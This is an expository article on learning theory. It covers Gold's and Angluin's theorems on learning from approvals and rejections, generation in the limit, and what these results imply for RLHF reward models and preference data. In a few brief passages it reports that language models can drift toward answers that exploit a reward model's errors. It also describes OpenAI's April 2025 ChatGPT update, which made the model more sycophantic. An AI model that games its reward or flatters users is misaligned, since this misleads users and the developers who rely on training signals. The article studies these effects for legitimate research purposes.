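# Learning from approved examples alone and from explicit rejections: formal results and what they imply for reward models

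## Approvals, rejections and comparisons as training data

Computational learning theory studies what a learner can work out about an unknown set from examples. In some settings the learner sees only members of the set, while in others it also sees non-members, labeled as such. E. Mark Gold separated the two settings in a 1967 mathematical model of language learning and proved that members alone are often not enough. According to *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026), he started from a psycholinguistic claim, now disputed, that infants learn grammar only from correct sentences.

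Large language models have revived the question of whether learning requires explicit rejections, because they learn to write grammatical text from a corpus in which nobody has marked the errors. Developers then train the models further on people's judgments of individual answers, and can either use only the answers people approved or also include the ones people rejected.

Suppose a railway company wants an assistant to answer questions about tickets. Its staff collect a thousand answers they would be happy to send, and developers train a language model on them. None of the answers promises a refund. Perhaps the company does not let the assistant promise money, or perhaps none of those customers had a cancelled train. The answers fit both explanations. If the staff knew that one question in ten concerns refunds, the absence of promises would suggest the first explanation, but that knowledge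 is about how they gathered the answers and is not contained in the answers themselves. The assistant's response to the first customer who wants money back will therefore depend on its earlier training and on the assumptions the developers built in.

Suppose the staff also read the assistant's own drafts for a week and mark the unacceptable ones, including one that promises a customer £40 within five days. That mark provides direct evidence on the refund question, while another thousand approved answers might have added none.

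### Sets, labels and silence

An *output* is anything the assistant might produce. For a system that answers questions, it is simplest to count a question and its answer together as one output. The *target set* is the unknown set of acceptable outputs that the learner must learn. The *hypothesis class* is the collection of candidate target sets that the learner considers possible. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) interpret each candidate as a possible "world" and each output as a statement, so each world determines which statements are accurate. They acknowledge that real statements are not always clearly accurate or inaccurate, and railway staff would surely disagree about some answers too.

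An *approval*, or positive example, is an output shown to the learner as acceptable, meaning as a member of the target set. A *rejection*, or negative example, is an output shown with the explicit label "unacceptable". Both terms describe what the learner is shown, which can be wrong, so a rejected output may in fact belong to the target set. An *unlabelled output* is one that the learner sees without being told whether it is acceptable, such as a draft that the staff never marked.

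Most possible outputs fall into none of these categories, because the learner never sees them. Their absence from the data doesn't mean that the staff rejected them. The staff approved only answers they happened to look at, so even a thousand approved answers don't mark the limits of what is acceptable, although they can easily seem to.

Suppose there are two candidate sets. The broad set contains every accurate and polite answer, and the narrow set contains the same answers except those that promise a refund. If the broad set is the target, staff may eventually approve an answer that promises a refund, which would eliminate the narrow set. If the narrow set is the target, every answer staff could approve also belongs to the broad set, so no number of approvals can eliminate the broad set, but rejecting the £40 draft eliminates it immediately.

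How much a learner can infer from one rejection depends on the hypothesis class, because a rejection rules out exactly the candidates that contain the rejected output. With only those two candidates, the rejection identifies the right one. If the class also includes a third, in which the assistant may promise refunds of up to £30, the same rejection leaves the learner with two sets to choose between.

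People who train language models usually collect *comparisons*, which are judgements that one of two outputs is better, without any verdict on whether either is acceptable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example in which a user asks two models who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma, who had left office years before, the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, and the user prefers Ramaphosa. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on training language models shows two explanations of why the sky is blue. The winning explanation mentions the scattering of short wavelengths, and the losing one attributes the colour to "basically just physics". Both losing answers go into the same column of a dataset, although one is false and the other is only vague.

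The preferred answers are no more reliable as a list of acceptable outputs. Lambert points out in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the preferred answer is often not correct in itself, and that the answers in a comparison may all be right or all be wrong. If the railway's assistant drafts two promises of a refund, one curt and one courteous, the staff can prefer the courteous one but find neither acceptable.

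### How the judgements enter training

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in view of the text so far. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large corpus. *Supervised fine-tuning* then continues the training on approvals. For a question x and an approved answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the developers adjust the model to reduce the loss

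−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token. In plain words, the model becomes more likely to produce the approved answer, token by token. Developers usually leave the tokens of the question out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer and not to ask. Lambert puts the minimum for a useful result in one domain at 1,000 to 10,000 good samples, so the railway's thousand answers would be a small but not absurd dataset.

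This loss has no term for unacceptable answers. The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to one, so raising the probability of the approved answer lowers the total probability of the others. But acceptable answers that nobody collected lose probability in the same way as bad ones.

Fine-tuning also requires somebody to supply good answers. Liu and colleagues give this as a main reason for moving on to comparisons, because good answers are expensive to write in quantity, qualities like tone and harmlessness are hard to pin down in a single correct response, and people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. Developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which learns from human judgements to score outputs and then guides the training of another model. To build one, developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer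 with one that returns a single number, and adjust the model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher score. The usual formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between the two scores.

A reward model can also learn from approvals and rejections of single answers, without comparing pairs. An *outcome reward model* trains on answers labeled "correct" or "incorrect" and returns the probability that an answer is correct. This requires questions for which someone can say what "correct" means.

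Once the reward model exists, the language model generates answers to a fresh batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the score, π_ref is the model as it stood after fine-tuning, KL measures how far the new model has moved away from it, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model under strong optimisation can drift towards answers that exploit its errors. The whole sequence, from fine-tuning through the reward model to this last step, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

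A simpler way to use the scores is *rejection sampling*. The language model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each question, and the developers fine-tune it on the highest-scoring one. Despite the method's name, the discarded answers never enter the fine-tuning, so the language model again trains on approvals alone. People's judgments of bad answers affect it only through the reward model, whose scores determine which answers are kept.

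Current recipes mix these kinds of data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), by Chang, Cheng and colleagues, gives the fullest recent account, describing an eight-stage recipe that their team at Amazon built on an openly available base model. Another common arrangement follows fine-tuning with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs, without a separate reward model. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

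| Step | What the learner receives | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Approvals | Rufus-Air: 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets |
| Direct preference optimisation | Comparisons | Olmo 3: 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The model's own answers, each with a verdict from an automatic check | Rufus-Air: reasoning and coding problems |
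| Training a reward model | Mostly comparisons | Skywork-Reward-V2, which the Rufus-Air team took ready-made |
| Reinforcement learning against a reward model | The model's own answers, each with a score | Rufus-Air: 75,815 prompts |

The automatic checks come closest to the theory's approvals and rejections, since a program can often determine whether a single answer is right or wrong. They work only where such a program exists. For open-ended answers, Chang and colleagues use a learned score instead, and they put that stage last because a model can game it most easily.

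For the approvals in the first row, Chang and colleagues used public answers as they found them, many written by other language models, and commissioned no new human annotation. An approval at this scale often means that an answer passed the filters of some public dataset, not necessarily that a person read it and thought it acceptable.

In preference data, the label "rejected" is even further from its meaning in the theory. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, reports that nearly everyone trains on pairwise rankings and reduces each one to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. In 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, the chosen answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. The label records which model wrote the answer, so some of the rejected answers may have been perfectly good. *Olmo 3* (2025) found that this contrast can still be useful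 in training, but it does not make the losing answers rejections in the theory's sense.

Rufus-Air reports average scores from one reward model run over three preference datasets. The "rejected" answers in one dataset averaged 12.08, while the "chosen" answers in another averaged −4.23. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by these averages, because the scores share no common zero. For the same reason, one cannot assume without further evidence that every answer above a given score, whether zero or any other, is acceptable.

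Karbasi and colleagues prove that a learner given only approvals usually cannot determine whether a language model's outputs all lie within the target set, and that a learner also given rejections eventually can, for any countable hypothesis class. They take this as theoretical support for RLHF. But their successful learner eventually receives a correct label for every possible output, whereas a reward model typically receives comparisons between a tiny fraction of them. Unless comparisons can substitute for labels, the result supports RLHF only indirectly at best.

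### What counts as success

A theorem about rejections also depends on what the learner has to achieve. The strictest demand is *identification in the limit*. The learner sees examples one at a time and names a candidate set after each. It succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it names the target set and never changes its answer again. It need not be able to tell when its answer is final. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two candidates, the set of all strings of letters and the set of all strings of even length. A learner that guesses the even-length set until it sees an odd-length string, then switches permanently, always ends up right. But for any number of examples fixed in advance, an adversary can choose only even-length strings, so that the learner can't tell which candidate is the target. Identification in the limit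 therefore doesn't guarantee a bound on the number of examples required.

*PAC learning* (for "probably approximately correct") starts from a finite random sample and does not require the learner to identify the target set exactly. The learner must, with a probability chosen beforehand (say 95%), return a set that misjudges at most a chosen share (say 1%) of further outputs from the same source. If one in a thousand questions is about refunds, the railway's assistant can get every one of them wrong and still meet this standard.

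The requirement closest to what people want from an assistant is that it *produce acceptable outputs*, including ones it has not seen before. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version, the learner must from some point on produce only new members of the target set. It can do this while staying within a small, safe part of the set, like an assistant that only ever quotes the timetable. A learner can therefore succeed without being able to say where the target set ends or to do a reward model's job of judging outputs that someone else wrote.

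Under each of these standards, rejections might make possible something that no number of approvals could achieve, or they might only reduce the number of examples needed, and in some cases they might add nothing. It also matters whether any advantage remains when some labels are wrong or when the person providing them chose them for a purpose.

Any product that asks users to rate its answers risks collecting wrong and self-interested labels. In May 2025 OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with its 25 April update to ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are close to approvals and rejections in the sense of the theory. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with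 them. It also believed the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI still considers such feedback often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a user may give a thumbs-down because the answer was false or because it was true and unwelcome, and the learner receives the same label in both cases.

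## Naming the acceptable set exactly: Gold's and Angluin's theorems

Identification in the limit requires the learner to end up naming exactly the right set. A learner that eventually receives a correct label, approved or rejected, for every output can do this for any class whose members can be listed. From approvals alone, it fails on some very simple classes. In 1980, Dana Angluin published a condition that determines the classes for which approvals suffice.

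### Text and informant

In Gold's model, a source picks a target set from the hypothesis class and sends the learner an endless stream of examples. The learner knows the class but not the target. A *text* is a stream that shows every member of the target set at least once and nothing else, so it contains only approvals. An *informant* shows every possible output at least once, labeled as in or out of the target set, so it contains both approvals and rejections. Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, allows the examples to come in any order as long as each occurs at least once. The learner therefore cannot rely on order or frequency, since a text may repeat one output a thousand times before showing another.

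A learner identifies a class if it succeeds for every target in the class and on every permitted stream for that target. Learnability is a property of classes rather than single sets, because a learner can always identify a class with only one candidate by naming that candidate from the start.

The theorems concern *countable* classes, whose members can be arranged in a finite or infinite list L₁, L₂, L₃, … This restriction is mild because, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) points out, there are only countably many sets whose membership a computer program can decide. The learner must also be able to check whether a given output belongs to a given candidate set, and every candidate set has at least one member. The examples below use the numbers 1, 2, 3, … as outputs. This loses no generality, because all the possible answers of an assistant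 could be numbered in the same way.

### Why both labels always suffice

Gold proved that a learner can identify every countable class from an informant. His method is called *identification by enumeration*. After each example, the learner goes through the list of candidates from the beginning and names the first one that agrees with all the labels so far.

Let K be the target and let L_z be the first candidate on the list that equals K. Each earlier candidate differs from K, so some output belongs to one of the two sets and not the other. The informant eventually shows that output with its correct label, which permanently rules out the earlier candidate. L_z is never ruled out, because the labels are correct. Only z − 1 candidates come before L_z, so all of them are ruled out after finitely many steps, and from then on the learner always names L_z.

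The learner only moves forward along the list, so it changes its answer at most z − 1 times. There is no bound on how long this takes, because the learner keeps each wrong candidate until it sees a particular kind of output.

Only a rejection can rule out a wrong candidate that contains the whole target, as with the railway's broad and narrow sets. Any other wrong candidate lacks some member of the target, so an approval of that member rules the candidate out.

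The proof also needs at most z − 1 of the informant's labels, one to rule out each wrong candidate that comes before the target. The informant has to label everything else only because nobody knows in advance which labels will matter.

### Why approvals alone can fail

Gold's best-known counterexample is the class that contains every finite set of numbers and also the set of all numbers. This class is easy to learn from an informant. The learner names the set of all numbers until it sees a rejection, and after that it names the set of numbers approved so far. This works because a single rejection shows that the target is finite, and the approved examples eventually include every member of a finite target.

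Without rejections, the learner has to choose a default guess. Suppose it starts by naming the set of all numbers and the target is {1, 2, 3}. The text only repeats 1, 2 and 3, which all belong to the set of all numbers, so nothing ever contradicts the guess. Kalavasis and colleagues call this overgeneralization. If the learner instead always names the set of numbers it has seen so far, it succeeds on every finite target, but when the target is the set of all numbers, it names one finite set after another forever.

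Gold showed that no cleverer strategy escapes this dilemma. Suppose that some learner does identify every finite set from text. An *adversary*, meaning an imagined opponent who knows the learner's method and chooses the stream to defeat it, proceeds in stages:

1. The adversary shows the number 1 again and again. If this went on for ever, the stream would be a text for {1}, so at some step the learner must name {1}. The adversary waits for that step.
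2. The adversary now shows 2 again and again. The whole stream so far, continued in this way, would be a text for {1, 2}, so at some later step the learner must name {1, 2}.
3. The adversary then shows 3 until the learner names {1, 2, 3}, and continues through all the numbers in the same way.

Each stage ends after finitely many steps, because by assumption the learner succeeds on every finite set. So every number eventually appears, and the complete stream is a text for the set of all numbers. But on this stream the learner names {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, so it is wrong infinitely often and fails on the set of all numbers. A learner could avoid this only if there is some stage whose finite set it never names. The adversary then stays at that stage forever, and the learner fails on that finite set.

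Every example in this stream is correct, and the argument holds no matter how much the learner can compute. The number of candidates does not cause the failure either, because the class of all finite sets is infinite and a learner can still identify any set in it from approvals. Adding one infinite set to that class makes it unlearnable.

The same argument works for any endless chain of growing sets together with their union. In the railway example, suppose the assistant may promise refunds either up to some whole-pound cap or of any amount. If the staff have approved refunds of £5, £12 and £30, the cap could be £30 or higher, or there could be no cap. A learner that always guesses the highest refund approved so far will eventually find the cap if there is one, but will always be wrong if there isn't. If the staff reject a promise of £40, they show that there is a cap and that it is below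 £40. The rejection alone leaves 40 candidates, from £0 to £39, and approvals can then identify the right one.

A real railway company never refunds more than the price of its most expensive ticket, so it has finitely many possible caps and Gold's theorem does not apply. Approvals alone would then be enough to identify the cap in the limit. This might still take a long time, because the learner names the right cap only after someone has approved a refund of exactly that amount.

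Gold's theorem also covers the *regular languages*, one of the simplest classes of formal languages, because they include every finite set of strings and some infinite ones. This result brought the theorem into the debate about how children learn language. The argument is that if children hear only correct sentences, something innate must prevent them from settling on a grammar that permits too much. Johnson (2004) reports that people often regard Gold's theorem as the precise mathematical form of this argument, although views differ about what the theorem shows. The theorem alone does not establish that anything is innate. It rules out success on a class that contains all finite sets and an infinite one, so a learner that considers fewer candidates may still succeed, and the theorem does not show where such a restriction would come from.

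### Tell-tale sets

Angluin's theorem describes the restrictions that are enough. A *tell-tale set* for a candidate L is a finite part T of L such that no other candidate in the class contains T and lies entirely inside L. Once the learner has seen all of T approved, it can safely name L, because the target cannot be a smaller candidate inside L. If L is wrong in some other way, an approval will eventually contradict it.

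As stated in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the theorem is that a learner can identify a countable class from text if and only if every candidate in the class has a tell-tale set.

In Gold's class, each finite set is its own tell-tale set. The set of all numbers has none, because any finite part of it is itself a smaller candidate. One candidate without a tell-tale set makes the whole class unlearnable from approvals.

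*Why tell-tale sets are enough.* Suppose that every candidate has a tell-tale set. After each approval, the learner names the first candidate on the list that contains all the approved outputs and whose tell-tale set has been fully approved. (If there is none, it names anything.) Let L_z again be the first candidate equal to the target K. Its tell-tale set is finite, so all of it eventually appears in the text, and from then on L_z meets both requirements. If an earlier candidate lacks some member of K, an approval eventually rules it out. Otherwise it contains K and is larger, and it never meets the second requirement. If its tell-tale set were fully approved, that set would lie inside K, making K a strictly smaller candidate that contains it, which the definition forbids. So the learner eventually names L_z and keeps to it.

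To see why they are necessary, suppose some learner identifies the class from text, and let L be any candidate. There must be a finite sequence of approvals from L after which the learner names L and keeps naming it, whatever further members of L it sees. Otherwise, an adversary could show members of L until the learner named another set, then show the next item on a fixed list of L's members, and repeat this forever. That stream would be a text for L on which the learner is wrong infinitely often.

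Let T be the set of outputs in that finite sequence, and suppose a strictly smaller candidate L′ contained T. A text for L′ could begin with the sequence and then list every member of L′. Every output in this text also belongs to L, so the learner would name L forever and fail on L′. Since the learner identifies the whole class, no such L′ exists, and T is a tell-tale set for L.

A learner that has to run as a computer program needs tell-tale sets to exist, and it also needs a procedure that lists the elements of each candidate's tell-tale set. Kalavasis and colleagues state a stronger form of Angluin's condition that includes this second requirement.

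Any class with finitely many candidates passes the test. We can build a tell-tale set for L by picking, for each strictly smaller candidate inside L, a member of L that the smaller candidate lacks. In the railway's original example, a single acceptable promise of a refund is a tell-tale set for the broad set. The learner can therefore name the narrow set until it sees such a promise approved, then switch to the broad set, and it will end up right whichever set is correct.

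As noted earlier, approvals can never eliminate the broad set when the narrow set is the target, but the learner can still name the narrow set by default. It can never be sure, though, that no approved refund is still to come. Approvals alone succeed in the limit only when the learner has such a cautious default, and in Gold's class any default cautious enough to identify every finite set fails to identify the set of all numbers.

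### Multiples of a number

An infinite class can avoid this trouble even if it includes the set of all numbers. For example, let the candidate L_i contain the multiples of i, so that L₂ contains the even numbers and L₁ contains every number. Approvals suffice for this class, by an argument worked out here.

The learner names the multiples of the greatest common divisor of all the numbers approved so far. If the target is L_k, every approved number is a multiple of k, so their greatest common divisor is too. The text eventually includes k itself, and from then on the greatest common divisor cannot be larger than k, so it equals k.

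Suppose the target is the set of multiples of 6 and the text begins with 24, 36 and 30. The learner names the multiples of 24, then of 12, then of 6, reaching the right answer before it sees the number 6. Each change replaces the current number with one of its proper divisors, so a learner that starts at 24 can change its answer at most four times, whatever the target is.

The tell-tale set for L_i is {i}. If another candidate L_j contains i, then j divides i, and L_j contains every multiple of i. So L_j cannot be a proper subset of L_i. Karbasi and colleagues prove that an algorithm can detect false outputs wherever identification from approvals is possible. They use this class as an example, but their remark that no algorithm can detect false outputs for it is mistaken, because it contradicts their theorem.

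The set of all numbers remains consistent with every text in this class, but this does no harm because the learner does not name that set until the greatest common divisor has fallen to 1. Any single approval also leaves only finitely many candidates. The number 24, for example, belongs to just eight, one for each of its divisors. Angluin proved that this property, known as *finite thickness*, is enough to make a class of decidable sets identifiable from text. Gold's class lacks it, because 24 belongs to infinitely many finite sets and all of them remain candidates after it is approved.

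### Rejections alone

A learner does not, in general, do better with rejections alone than with approvals alone, even though rejections can rule out guesses that are too large. Suppose a stream shows every output outside the target, each labeled "unacceptable", and nothing else. Identifying a class of sets from such streams is exactly as hard as identifying the class of their *complements* from text, where the complement of a set contains every output not in the set.

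The proof, worked out here, swaps the labels. A complete stream of rejections for a set L lists exactly the members of L's complement, so it is a text for the complement if we read "unacceptable" as "acceptable". If a learner can identify the complements from text, we can feed it the rejections as if they were approvals and take the complement of whatever it names, which gives us a learner that identifies the original class from rejections. The same swap turns any learner from rejections into a learner from text for the complements.

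A learner that sees only rejections risks guessing a set that is too small, because no rejection can show that the set leaves out something acceptable. A company that collected only complaints about its assistant could eliminate rules that allow too much, but it would have no evidence against a rule that forbids nearly everything.

Consider the class of sets that leave out at least one number but only finitely many. A learner can identify these sets from rejections by always guessing the set of all numbers not yet rejected. It cannot identify them from approvals, because the set of all numbers except 1 has no tell-tale set. For any finite part T of that set, there is a number m other than 1 that is not in T, and the set of all numbers except 1 and m contains T and is strictly smaller. Exchanging the labels shows that a learner cannot identify the finite sets from rejections alone.

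| Hypothesis class | Approvals alone | Rejections alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finite sets of numbers | Yes | No | Yes |
| All sets that leave out finitely many numbers (at least one) | No | Yes | Yes |
| All finite sets, and the set of all numbers | No | No | Yes |
| The multiples of i, for each i from 2 upwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the multiples, a learner that sees only rejections can name the smallest i with no rejected multiple so far. If the target is the set of multiples of k, every smaller number lies outside it and is eventually rejected, while no multiple of k ever is, so the learner settles on k.

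Learning Gold's class, in the third row, requires both labels because the learner must recover from guesses that are too large, which approvals cannot correct, and guesses that are too small, which rejections cannot correct. So the theory supports adding rejections to approvals but gives no reason to replace approvals with them.

### How fast the error falls with random data

So far we have assumed the worst stream of examples the rules allow. Kalavasis and colleagues study the same problem with examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. They ask how quickly the learner's probability of naming a wrong set falls as the number of draws n grows. When the learner receives only approvals, the distribution gives positive probability to every member of the target and zero to everything else. When it receives both approvals and rejections, every possible output has positive probability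 and comes with its correct label.

A learner achieves the rate R(n) if, for every such distribution, there are positive constants C and c such that

probability of a wrong answer after n draws ≤ C · R(c · n) for all n.

The constants may depend on the distribution, but the function R must be the same for all of them. For any countable class that contains two different sets with a member in common, Kalavasis and colleagues prove the following:

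- From approvals alone, if the class meets Angluin's condition, learners can achieve rates as close to e⁻ⁿ as one likes. More exactly, for any function g that grows more slowly than n, some learner achieves the rate e^(−g(n)).
- From approvals alone, if the class does not meet the condition, there is no rate at all. For every learner there is a distribution under which the probability of error does not fall to zero.
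- From both labels, some learner achieves the rate e⁻ⁿ, whatever the class.

No learner can do better than e⁻ⁿ in any of these cases. Suppose two candidates share an output x that comes up at least half the time under either target. Then all n draws are x with probability at least 1/2ⁿ. Such a sample looks the same under both targets, so a learner that sees it must be wrong about one of them at least half the time. Rejections do not help, because the sample contains none.

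Gold's class therefore remains unlearnable from approvals alone, even when the examples arrive in random order. For a class that meets Angluin's condition, adding rejections improves the guaranteed rate only from almost exponential to exponential. Kalavasis and colleagues also find several cases in which approvals alone achieve the exponential rate, e⁻ⁿ, including classes with finitely many candidates and classes whose candidates are all finite sets.

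The guarantees differ slightly because the learners choose the length of their batches differently. Both divide the data into batches, run a learner that succeeds in the limit on each batch, and take a vote among the answers. This works if the batches are long enough for most of the answers to be right, but the necessary length depends on the unknown distribution. With both labels, the learner can estimate this length. It trains on batches from one half of the data, checks the guesses against the labels in the other half, and picks the shortest length at which fewer than a quarter of the guesses are contradicted. With approvals alone, this check would miss every guess that is too large, so the learner instead slowly lengthens the batches as the data grow. This leaves it with fewer votes and a slightly worse rate.

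An exponential rate can still be slow in practice because of the constants. When the target set is the multiples of k, a learner that guesses the greatest common divisor of its examples is right once it has drawn k. If each draw produces k with probability p, the probability of error after n draws is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. But if p is one in a million, it takes about three million draws to bring this bound to 5%. The learner may well find k sooner from other multiples, but we can't tell from the rate alone whether it will.

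### What the model assumes

Gold's model gives the learner unlimited time, unlimited computation and a complete stream of data. Karbasi and colleagues, who make the same assumptions, point out that such favorable conditions strengthen the negative results, because failure under them cannot be due to a shortage of data or computing power. The same conditions weaken the positive result about informants, because a learner that succeeds under them may be of no use under ordinary ones.

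Unlimited time means the learner has no deadline for being right, so a developer who stops after any given number of examples might stop too early without knowing it.

The assumption that the stream is complete is further from practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and an informant would eventually have to label every one. Rufus-Air's nine million fine-tuning examples are negligible by comparison. Gaps matter when they cover the outputs on which two candidates differ. If nobody ever labels an answer about refunds, identification by enumeration can stay forever with a candidate that is wrong only about refunds. The same can happen with approvals alone. If the target contains the multiples of 6 but the stream shows only multiples of 12, a learner that uses the greatest common divisor never gets below 12. The labels must also be correct, since a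 single false one would make identification by enumeration discard the target permanently.

The learner may have to test every candidate that comes before the target on the list. If the candidates were computer programs 1,000 bits long, there would be about 10³⁰¹ of them, too many for any machine to test. Efficiency is a separate subject within the field. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys it both for approvals alone and for approvals and rejections together.

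## Producing acceptable outputs and judging them

An assistant only has to write acceptable answers, not identify the whole set of them. Approved examples alone are enough to learn this under very weak assumptions, but they are usually not enough to judge whether a model ever writes an unacceptable answer.

### Producing new members of the target set

Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the task of writing acceptable answers *generation in the limit*. As in Gold's model, the learner sees a text for an unknown target K from a countable class, but after each approval it produces one output instead of naming a set. From some point on, every output must be a new member of K, though the learner gets no feedback on its outputs. Every candidate must be infinite so that the learner cannot run out of new members. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every such class,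 including the classes that no learner can identify from approvals.

The railway's refund rules, which have either a whole-pound cap or no cap, show how this is possible. Suppose every candidate set also contains infinitely many accurate answers that promise no money. The learner may never learn whether there is a cap, but if it promises no more than the highest approved refund, its answers are acceptable either way.

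The *closure* of the approvals is the set of outputs that belong to every candidate containing all the approvals seen so far. A new output from the closure is always safe. For a class with finitely many candidates, the learner needs nothing else. Suppose one candidate contains the even numbers and 1, 3 and 5, while the other contains the odd numbers and 2. They share four numbers, so five different approvals always reveal which is the target. More generally, let m be the size of the largest finite overlap among any group of candidates. After m + 1 different approvals, the candidates that contain them all share more than m members, so they must share infinitely many, and the learner never runs out of safe new outputs.

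In an infinite class, the closure may contain nothing new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a class in which each candidate consists of an arithmetic progression, such as 10, 20, 30, …, plus any finite set of extra numbers. Everything the learner has seen might be an extra, so it can't be certain of any further number. It can still succeed by adding the difference between the two largest approved numbers to the larger one. The learner eventually sees two members of the progression larger than all the extras, and from then on its outputs belong to the progression.

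### Critical sets

The general algorithm depends on the order of the candidates in the list. A candidate is *critical* if it contains all the approvals so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. After t approvals, the learner takes the last critical candidate among the first t and produces its smallest new member.

Let L_i again contain the multiples of i, and let the target be L₂, the even numbers. The text begins 12, 24, 36, 8, 10, and the learner skips numbers it has already produced.

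| Step | New approval | Candidates that fit, among those considered | Last critical candidate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | L₁ | L₁ | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 24 | L₁, L₂ | L₂ | 2 |
| 3 | 36 | L₁, L₂, L₃ | L₂ | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | L₁, L₂, L₄ | L₄ | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | L₁, L₂ | L₂ | 6 |

At step 3, the multiples of 3 fit all the approvals but are not critical, because some of them are odd and therefore outside L₂. At step 4, the learner uses the wrong set, the multiples of 4, but its output is still even. A learner that used the first candidate that fits would stay with L₁, the set of all numbers, forever, because no approval can rule it out.

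To see why the algorithm always works, let L_z be the first candidate equal to K. An earlier candidate that lacks some member of K drops out when that member appears in the text. After finitely many steps, every earlier candidate that still fits contains K, so L_z is critical from then on. Any later critical candidate is a subset of K, because L_z comes before it and fits the approvals. So once the learner also considers at least z candidates, the last critical one is K or a subset of K, and all of its members are acceptable.

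This does not identify K, because the learner never determines which of the critical candidates is K. Checking whether one infinite set lies inside another may also be impossible for any program, so the full algorithm compares only finite initial parts of the candidates and extends those parts as it runs.

A learner could satisfy this definition without ever mentioning refunds, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a version with prompts. At each step, the learner receives the beginning of an output, such as a customer's question, and must complete it to form a new member of K. This is possible for every countable class of infinite sets, as long as every candidate set contains arbitrarily long completions of each prompt. Under that condition, the railway's assistant would eventually answer every refund question acceptably, even one unlike any in the approvals, though it might do so only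 by referring the customer to the ticket office.

Rejections alone would also be enough to produce acceptable outputs, by an argument worked out here. Suppose a stream shows every output outside K, labeled "unacceptable", and the learner produces members of the first candidate that contains no rejected output. Any candidate listed before K that has a member outside K is ruled out when that member appears in the stream. Any that is never ruled out lies inside K, so the learner eventually settles on K or a subset of it. This simple method, which fails with approvals, therefore works with rejections.

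### How many approvals and how many mistakes

For infinite classes, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem does not bound the number of approved examples the learner needs. According to *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026), Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Generation* that even simple classes may require more examples than any computable bound.

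A learner can make far fewer mistakes than the number of approvals it needs before it stops making them. In the example with the even and odd numbers, a learner can output only the four shared numbers until the text has used them up. It must then guess, and if it guesses wrong, the next approval corrects it, so its only mistake may come late. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) prove in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* that with N candidates a learner can make at most log₂ N mistakes, rounded down, which is 19 for a million candidates. For an infinite list, the bound grows with the logarithm of the target's position. But a learner that achieves this bound has to give up the best known guarantees on how soon the mistakes stop.

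Kalavasis and colleagues show that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm achieves the exponential rate e⁻ⁿ from approvals alone when these are independent random draws. For identification, they could guarantee that rate for every class only with both approvals and rejections. By these measures, a learner that only has to produce acceptable outputs has little need for rejections.

### What the generator leaves out

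Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids sets that are too large by moving to smaller and smaller ones, so it may end up producing only a small part of K. They left open whether a generator could avoid this. A generator has *exact breadth* if, from some point on, the outputs it can produce are exactly the members of K it has not yet seen.

From approvals alone, a generator can achieve exact breadth only for classes that a learner can identify. If a generator had exact breadth, its possible outputs and the approvals together would make up K. A learner could then check the candidates against this combined set as if it were an informant, and settle on K by enumeration. This argument requires a way to check which outputs the generator can produce. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas first proved the result for generators that allow such a check, including any that write one token at a time,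 as language models do. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), they then proved it for all generators.

Covering all but finitely many members of K is easier. An example is again the sets that leave out at least one number but only finitely many, which no learner can identify from approvals. After t approvals, the generator can produce any new number greater than t. Once t passes the largest number missing from K, all these outputs are acceptable, and the generator leaves out only finitely many members of K.

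The range of the example generator worked out here changes at every step. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if the range must eventually stop changing, even this weaker breadth is possible only for identifiable classes. A developer who stops training and releases a fixed model would want a range that has stopped changing. Even if the range may keep changing, the weaker breadth is impossible for the regular languages.

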